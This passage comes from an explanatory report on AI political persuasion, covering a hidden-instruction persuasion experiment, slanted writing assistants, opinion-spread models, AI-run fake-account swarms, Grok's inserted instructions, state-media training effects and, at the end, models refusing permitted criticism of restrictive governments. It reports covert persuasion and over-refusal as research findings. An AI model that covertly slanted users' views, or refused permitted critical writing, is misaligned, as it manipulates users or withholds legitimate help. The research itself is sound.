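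Some of these mentions did not really argue the assigned side. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did. If each of these people had moved as far as the people in the open conversation did, the average effect on the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that. So having few chances to argue the assigned side cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the messages removed about four fifths of what was left.

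The reverse calculation, dividing 0.034 by 0.51, gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for each person reached, still far below 0.36. This assumes the hidden instruction did not influence people who never had such a conversation, which is reasonable but not certain, since some of them saw a hedged mention.

The mentions were weak partly because they were short. A mention typically took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, whereas the open chatbot wrote 212 words about basic income and participants could reply to its arguments. If persuasion depends on supplying many facts, as the laboratory experiments suggest, one or two sentences can't persuade people much. The mentions opposing basic income were weaker still, because the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

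Timing accounts for another part of the gap between the two effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while a stealth mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had had an opening for a mention in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or about 0.14 for each person reached. These people were not a random subset, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again a month later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect remained, but they dropped the plan once they saw how small the stealth effect was. If the open conversation's effect had fallen to around 40% after a month, as in earlier experiments, it would still have been about 0.14, four times the stealth effect in the full sample.

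Velez and colleagues also found that people expected to offer the AI more openings for persuasion did not change their views more. They based these predictions on each person's conversations from before the experiment, and compared the third of people with the most predicted openings to the third with the fewest. The first group went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the second had 0.78.

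The chosen models could argue persuasively about basic income. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved views on it by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82.

A pilot test on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. Researchers paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For nine days in July, half of the participants had chatbots with a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and the other half had chatbots instructed to give both sides. The slanted chatbot moved views by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, five times the effect of the stealth mentions of basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero.

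The researchers did not register this pilot in advance, and few people would discuss social media at length without being paid. Still, the pilot bears on a case that the main experiment left out. A company can wait until users ask about a topic and then slant its chatbot's answer, which will be entirely about that topic, instead of inserting the topic into conversations about something else. The effect depends on how often people ask.

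### How often people bring up politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations broadly related to politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that opportunities for persuasion are rare. They found much the same on their own service, where 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a stealth campaign on either would have had far fewer opportunities than one on basic income.

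An earlier analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found that about half a percent of US conversations were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

These figures are shares of conversations, not of users. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have had 80 after eight weeks. If 0.51% of them are about elections, that is an average of 0.4 per user, or two for every five such users. A small group of users probably has most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues expect them to be people who already follow politics closely and whose views are usually hard to change.

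The September figures also come from a quiet week. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who wanted to keep out the Republican Spencer Pratt but was torn over how. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

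So people seek voting advice most on Election Day, when its effect has the least time to fade, and about the contests they know least about. The field experiment ended five weeks before the election, so it could not capture this. That doesn't overturn its result, since even on Election Day about 95% of conversations with Claude were about something other than voting. But an average over ordinary weeks is a poor guide to the effect a company could have by slanting its answers for a few days. All of these figures also describe a single product whose most common uses are work and school, and users of other chatbots may talk about politics more or less often.

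### What users noticed

The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than the control group did (see table). They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the service to a friend or to keep using it. Each of these differences is less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so most people probably noticed nothing unusual.

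Velez and colleagues argue that this limits what a company can do, because users would notice and leave if its chatbot raised politics more often or argued harder to get a larger effect. As a test, they had a model write an openly persuasive reply to each of 437 opening messages from stealth conversations. They scored this reply and the stealth reply with a program that predicts which answers users prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs.

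The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The stealth group said they trusted the service as much as the others did, and they sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid them $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay. Even without payment, a user with years of saved conversations might stay with a chatbot that seems a little biased.

Noticing the bias also did little to protect people. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more biased than the control group's chatbot, which talked about autumn, yet it still shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Detection instead threatens the company's reputation, and it takes only a few people to find the slant and publish it. Outsiders could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers, but a personalised campaign would be harder to catch this way.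 The chatbot in this experiment argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor would need accounts with different declared opinions to see the pattern.

### What could make the effect larger or smaller

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. People had weak opinions on the topic, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the chatbot and added features that steered users towards economics.

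Other features of the study limited the effect. The researchers kept the instruction restrained to avoid arousing suspicion, and they used only the system prompt. A developer could also use post-training, which raised persuasiveness considerably in the laboratory, and could give the chatbot biased sources. Participants had used the service for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A commercial chatbot that has helped someone for three years and carries no such warning might have more influence.

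The sample was also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters signed up, and 83% of participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. If engaged voters are harder to persuade, the effect on less engaged voters could be somewhat larger.

The result is fairly convincing evidence that dropping remarks into unrelated conversations is a weak way for a company to promote a single policy. It is less informative about a company that tilts its answers on every political question in the same direction for years. Velez and colleagues expect that auditors would find such a broad slant more easily, because it would appear in many more answers.

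### A small shift in a close vote

Even a weak method can change the outcome of a close vote. Suppose a million people vote on a ballot measure and 400,000 of them use the same chatbot, whose owner wants the measure to pass. About half of these users already support it, which leaves 200,000 opponents to persuade. If stealth persuasion changes the minds of one in a hundred of them, as in the hypothetical vote on basic income, 2,000 people switch from no to yes. Each switch adds a yes vote and removes a no vote, so the margin moves by 4,000. The measure would then pass if it would otherwise have failed by fewer than 4,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total.

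Votes that close are rare, and the company would have to know in advance which one to target. The estimate of one in a hundred is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. But the company would produce those 2,000 votes just by changing a paragraph in its system prompt, without hiring or visiting anyone. The calculation also leaves out people who change their minds because a friend did.

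### Warnings and suspicion of bias

A short warning before the conversation seems to protect people better than noticing the bias during it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

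In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Telling some people in the second experiment which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

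The warning did not measurably lower people's trust in AI in general, so it may have made them more careful about political argument without putting them off chatbots altogether. But people in these experiments read the warning immediately before the conversation, and they might soon stop reading one that appeared every day. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, a label and a warning barely reduced the number of people who chose a sponsored title, perhaps because people are more willing to defend a political opinion than a choice of novel.

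Orchinik and Rand leave to future work whether a warning makes people resist bad arguments in particular or arguments in general. The experiment in which ChatGPT argued truthfully for economists' views gives some idea of how much a warning weakens good arguments. For that experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) picked six popular beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the people they first recruited, 93% held at least one of these beliefs.

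One group saw nothing before the conversation. A second read that models have biases that AI companies try to correct, without being told which way those biases lean. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message as the third and also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

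Without any message, three rounds of conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The claim about training data reduced this effect by 23%, and adding the photograph reduced it by 28%, so most of the effect remained even among people who had just read that the chatbot favoured their opponents. The share of people who gave up their belief entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

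The transcripts show that people who had seen the photograph resisted by writing more than the control group and arguing back more. This would be useful against a dishonest chatbot, but here it helped people hold on to a mistake. People who had seen it were also less willing afterwards to let an AI challenge their opinions again, so a party that convinces its supporters that chatbots are hostile could keep some of them from consulting one at all.

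## How AI bias spreads from person to person

A chatbot can influence people who never use it. If someone asks an AI system to polish an online post, any slant the system adds reaches the writer's friends under the writer's name. This is a form of AI-mediated communication, meaning messages between people that an AI system drafts, edits, summarises or explains. Warnings about chatbots do little to help the friends, who think they are reading a person's opinion.

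### Writing with a slanted assistant

A slanted writing assistant can influence the writer first. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the tab key. For half of these participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

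People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue that it is good as people who wrote without one, and an assistant that criticised social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains part of this, since the effect on the posts was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

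The participants' own views shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The effects in the two directions were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, about six times the effect of eight weeks of stealth remarks about basic income. The writing assistant had an advantage in this comparison, because everyone had to write about the topic and answered the survey in the same session. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

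Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong. The model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own argument, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant with a mild bias would presumably have a much smaller effect.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that suggestions in favour of standardised testing shifted writers' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and shifted their views less, so some of the effect came from writing with the assistant. That part is closer to manipulation than to persuasion. Even the roughly 30% of writers who accepted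 no suggestions moved towards the assistant's position.

The second experiment fixed a weakness in the 2023 study, which had asked people about their earlier opinions only after they finished writing. The researchers instead measured opinions weeks in advance, on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Writers with a slanted assistant shifted their opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

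Warnings did not reduce the effect, whether people read them before or after writing. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, by contrast, a short warning roughly halved the effect of a conversation. The difference may be because people in a conversation know which arguments came from the AI, whereas writers may mistake the assistant's ideas for their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes such a process, in which writers stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones the AI presents. If so, even writers who reject a suggestion are still thinking about the topic as the assistant framed it.

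### How AI-assisted writing looks to readers

Writing tools can also change how readers see a writer's opinion even when nobody has told the tool to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their notes or their finished paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

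The researchers then showed both versions to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. Readers rated writers who had AI assistance 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, and rated their text 23.4 points more informative. These writers also seemed more hopeful and less angry. The distortions were smaller but still clear when the AI had only polished a complete paragraph.

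Most writers said they did not want to look more extreme, but warning them that this would happen made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to distort the stance least reduced it to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a developer has a commercial reason to leave the distortion in.

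The AI text also moved readers' views 1.4 points further than human-written paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable when the AI had changed this little.

A tool that favours one side would shift average opinion towards that side, while a tool that makes everyone sound more extreme strengthens both sides and might leave the average roughly where it was.

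### Edits that lean to one side

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested whether models favour one side when they edit. They had nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families turn one-sentence arguments into social media posts and improve existing posts from Twitter. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers instructed the models to preserve the original voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

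The researchers built five classifiers per topic to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checks whether the list is closer to the average for texts labelled "in favour" or for those labelled "against". The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one, so an edit that moves a post from 0.60 to 0.68 has a bias of 0.08. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a text's stance, because the writer would be unlikely to publish them.

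Gemma 3 12B, a small free model from Google, had a clear bias on all six topics in the Twitter test. It shifted posts in favour of abortion, feminism, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. In the drafting task, models nudged texts in favour of gun control. Models from different families mostly leaned the same way, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias.

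Political preference alone probably doesn't explain why a model favours both Clinton and Trump. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes writers sound more positive in general, and a classifier might misclassify enthusiasm as support. No human readers judged the edited posts, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured bias people would notice. But the scores do respond to political content, since the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed when the researchers added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the instructions.

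Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the leanings of their edits (0.41). On atheism, the models spoke favourably when asked directly, but their edits leaned against it. An auditor who only asks models for their opinions would miss this difference.

### How a small bias can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated what such edits could do to opinion across a whole social network. They started from a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which has some support from experiments with people, and added an AI editor. Suppose everyone has an opinion on the tram between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). Each round has three steps:

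1. Everyone writes a post, and the AI edits it. The edited post keeps a share m of the writer's view, and the AI pulls the rest towards its own neutral point, ν (the Greek letter nu). The opinion in the post is therefore m × the writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν.
2. Each person reads their neighbours' posts and averages the opinions in them, giving some neighbours more weight than others.
3. Each person forms a new opinion: λ × their initial view + (1 − λ) × that average. The weight λ measures how stubborn they are.

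Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.8 and the average initial view is 0.5. In the first round, the AI raises the average post by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, which is the one-off bias, or the effect of a single round of editing. Readers see an average of 0.56, so the average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.542.

In the second round, people write posts from this slightly more favourable position. The AI raises the average post to 0.594, and the average opinion rises to 0.566. Each rise in average opinion is 56% as large as the one before, so it settles at about 0.595. The final shift is 0.095, or 1.59 times the one-off bias.

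There is a general formula for cases where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, meaning that each person has as much total influence on others as everyone else does. The average opinion stops moving when it equals λ × the average initial view + (1 − λ) × the average opinion in the edited posts. Solving for that point gives:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

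The table applies the formula to other values, keeping the initial average at 0.5 and ν at 0.8.

| Weight on initial view (λ) | Share of view kept (m) | One-off bias | Multiplier | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 3.21 | 0.193 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 7.63 | 0.046 |

Stubborn people dampen the bias. With m at 0.8, the multiplier exceeds 1 only if λ is below about 0.44. The average also can't move past the AI's neutral point, so a strong bias soon reaches that limit. A very light bias can have a large multiplier and still barely shift the average. In the last row, the multiplier is more than twice that of the row above, but the final shift is only a quarter as large.

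Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. For these simulations, they replaced the simple formula for the AI's edits with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. In the simulations on abortion, 60% of users passed every post through the AI. Average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, and when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority.

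### How far to trust the model

The model used a real network but simulated the opinions spreading through it. The results depend on λ, which nobody has measured for this setting. At a λ of 0.3, 70% of a person's opinion comes from what others post. That share seems far too high for opinions on abortion, though perhaps not for opinions on an unfamiliar tram line. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so the shift could take weeks or decades. Over decades, other influences would probably outweigh it.

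Assuming constant use also makes the estimated shift larger. If the AI edits only one post in ten, chosen at random, this has the same effect in the formula as raising m from 0.8 to 0.98. With λ at 0.3, the final shift drops from 0.095 to about 0.013.

The model also assumes that the AI never changes, whereas companies replace their AI models and withdraw features. Turning off the AI editor would eventually return the average opinion to 0.5, because each person's initial view keeps pulling them back. Switching to another company's AI might not help much, because the measured biases were so similar.

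In the basic model, no one reacts against the AI either. Real readers might argue back or discount posts that sound machine-written. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. Judging faces is very different from judging abortion, and the participants knew the answer came from an AI, but the result suggests that people adopt some of a system's bias and resist the rest.

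Some of the model's simplifications instead lead it to understate how much bias spreads. In the model, the AI influences only readers, but the autocomplete experiments show that it can also shift the writer's views. Friends probably have more influence than a chatbot that brings up basic income uninvited, so their influence might build up even though the chatbot's did not over eight weeks.

The simple formula also fits poorly with Röttger and colleagues' results, because it moves every post towards one point, whereas they found that AI makes writers on both sides seem more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues' fitted curves largely avoid this problem, so their simulations are better evidence than the formula about which way opinion would move, but neither is good evidence about how far it would move. Measuring the distance would take an experiment on a working platform, with some groups of connected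 users getting a slanted editor and others a neutral one.

### Convergence through shared models

People who use the same model may also become more alike, whether or not their average opinion changes. Under the formula, two people with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 would publish posts expressing opinions of 0.32 and 0.80, so their disagreement would look a fifth smaller than it is.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made real writers come across as more alike. Readers' ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than their ratings of unaided ones on 22 of 29 measures, including clarity, emotion and the writer's apparent background. This happened partly because the AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Two political opponents using the same assistant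 might therefore sound like the same well-educated person, while still seeming further apart politically than they are.

How alike the texts become depends on the assistant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays were more alike when the model's suggestions were less varied. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by offering more varied suggestions. Choosing between companies may give people less variety than they expect, since the models learn from much the same internet text.

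There is little direct evidence that shared models make opinions converge, and similar writing doesn't prove that people think alike. However, experiments without AI suggest that even a weak bias can make groups converge if everyone shares it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews studies in which large groups invented categories for things they had never seen before. Individuals differed a lot, but their slight shared preferences led the groups to predictably similar results. A model that gives millions of people the same slight preference could plausibly have a similar effect, and Guilbeault and colleagues expect generative AI to become a new means of coordinating culture.

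### Accounts that fake agreement

Someone who wants to shift opinion can also add fake accounts to the network. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that AI could soon run such accounts in large, coordinated groups. It defines a swarm as a set of accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets are easier to detect because they mostly repeat the same messages on a schedule.

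Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry most about fabricated agreement. People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think, which works only if the others reached their views independently. When a hundred accounts oppose a proposed tram, their agreement is informative if they belong to a hundred residents who have each looked into it, but no more informative than a single opinion if one operator runs them all.

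The network formula also applies to fake accounts. Suppose accounts that always fully support the tram provide 5% of the influence on each resident. This is mathematically the same as an AI editor with m = 0.95 and ν = 1. With λ at 0.3 and an initial average of 0.5, the average opinion would rise by about 0.05. But the calculation assumes that the fake accounts reach everybody and that people give them as much weight as anyone else, which real operations have struggled to achieve.

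The best-known example is Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election, which people ran by hand. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI can make posts cheaper to write and help accounts hold conversations, but it doesn't automatically give those accounts an audience.

A Russian operation in October 2026 had the same difficulty. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how more than 50 fake personas on X posted about Israel and French politics shortly before the US midterms and an Israeli election. More than 1,000 other accounts reposted their posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days, but individual posts drew little genuine engagement. The reposting accounts added no text of their own, so they were much more like a traditional botnet than a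 swarm.

Other operations clearly use AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported shutting down two, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes fake journalists, a fake think tank and mass commenting. The Iranian network had seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), while some people working for the Russian think tank did not know who was behind it.

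A company can detect misuse of its own models, but it cannot see what an operator does with a free model run privately. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of how to detect such campaigns on Telegram, also treats botnets that run on language models as an established fact.

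This may seem to contradict Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, who see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are operating at scale. Much of the disagreement is about how much autonomy a swarm needs. They distinguish four levels:

- People use AI to write or translate posts.
- People direct a set of AI personas.
- AI agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision.
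- The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The OpenAI cases fit the first two levels, and the New York Times report suggests that some groups are reaching the third.

The evidence that these campaigns use AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI makes them more effective. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign whose operators published more articles after they adopted AI, with no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. This shows that AI made the articles easier to produce, but not that they changed more minds. Laboratory results on AI persuasion don't settle the question either, because social media users, unlike laboratory participants, can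 scroll past the messages.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that mix AI and people to come before autonomous swarms. The AI would write many versions of a message, and real people would choose one, adapt it and post it from their own accounts. Governments already know how to organise the people. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the Ethiopian government and its supporters at home and abroad ran coordinated campaigns on Twitter to promote the official account of the conflict. Platforms usually catch coordinated campaigns by looking for fake accounts or suspiciously similar posts, and a mixed campaign might contain neither.

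## How owners and governments tilt AI answers without a legal rule

A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, while someone who runs fake accounts has to find one. A tilt in the chatbot's answers reaches everyone who asks about the subject, and the company can add it with one line of instructions. A government with no power over the company can still influence the answers, on purpose or by accident, through the text that the model learns from or finds in a search.

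### Instructions from the owner

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people on X who had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often made similar claims, and so had President Trump, whom he was advising at the time. South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution.

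xAI published an explanation almost two days later. It said an employee had changed Grok's instructions early that morning without going through the normal review, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. It had also blamed an employee three months earlier, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Trump.

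SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it kept returning to the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to. A model's explanation of its own behavior is usually poor evidence, but a model can sometimes repeat what its system prompt contains. xAI agrees that the instruction existed, though outsiders can't check whether anyone senior wanted it there.

People caught the change quickly because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought someone had made a mistake that made the answer appear far more often than intended. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the hidden instruction applied only to relevant conversations, and most users probably did not notice it.

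Publishing system prompts lets outsiders test them, but the published record has had gaps. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison could not find one of that prompt's lines in any published version.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used one of the published prompts to audit "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok gives readers background on another user's post. They ran 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, through a copy of the feature five times each. Every answer contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and a second model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

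For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. In the researchers' statistical model, Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

The prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers left out each in turn. Only one accounted for the slant: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Leaving out that guideline cut the gap by 20 points, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

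Since the researchers changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the guideline caused the slant, at least in their copy of the feature. The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Presumably the model treats pro-choice views as mainstream, so telling it to challenge the mainstream tilts its output against them, and perhaps nobody at X intended that. The audit used a few posts from a 2016 dataset and covered only abortion.

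### Training text under state control

A government that controls its country's press also controls much of what a language model can learn about that country. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of this influence, five of them on China. It focuses on "state-coordinated media", its term for news that the state scripts or selects. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

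Researchers first searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword, but about average for those that mentioned football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

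OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the material in training, but the test doesn't show that the material affected their answers.

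To test whether training text affects a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, a free model from Meta trained on relatively little Chinese. They further pre-trained copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same dates on the same topics, or random web pages. They then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

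After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

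Of the six studies, only this one shows that state-scripted text causes more favourable answers, but it can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The study also concentrated the scripted articles near the end of a small model's training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be scattered among an enormous amount of other text.

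The researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, expecting the Chinese answers to draw more heavily on Chinese training text. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which were unlabelled and translated into the same language. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose it about half the time.

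When a language model was the judge, the figure was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, so the larger models had the wider gap. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but they don't show why. State-coordinated media is one possible reason. Chinese writing in general may also be more favourable to China, as the effect of the random web pages suggests, or the companies' post-training may work differently in Chinese.

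The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less media freedom, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with free media, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media also differ in other ways, such as wealth and how much text they put online.

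Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains the results together better than anything else. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the influence, but not about its size. The models in the main audits are old, but the team replicated the memorisation, two-language and cross-national results with the newest models at publication.

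Money may make the imbalance worse. State media can afford to give their articles away, while many independent newspapers charge readers. Some of these newspapers, including *The New York Times*, are also suing to keep AI companies from using their work.

### Refusals that match other countries' laws

AI models also seem to give some protection to governments that punish their critics, in countries where those governments' laws don't apply. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against such criticism. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

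On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the restrictive governments and 14% of requests to criticise the permissive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as these eight show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
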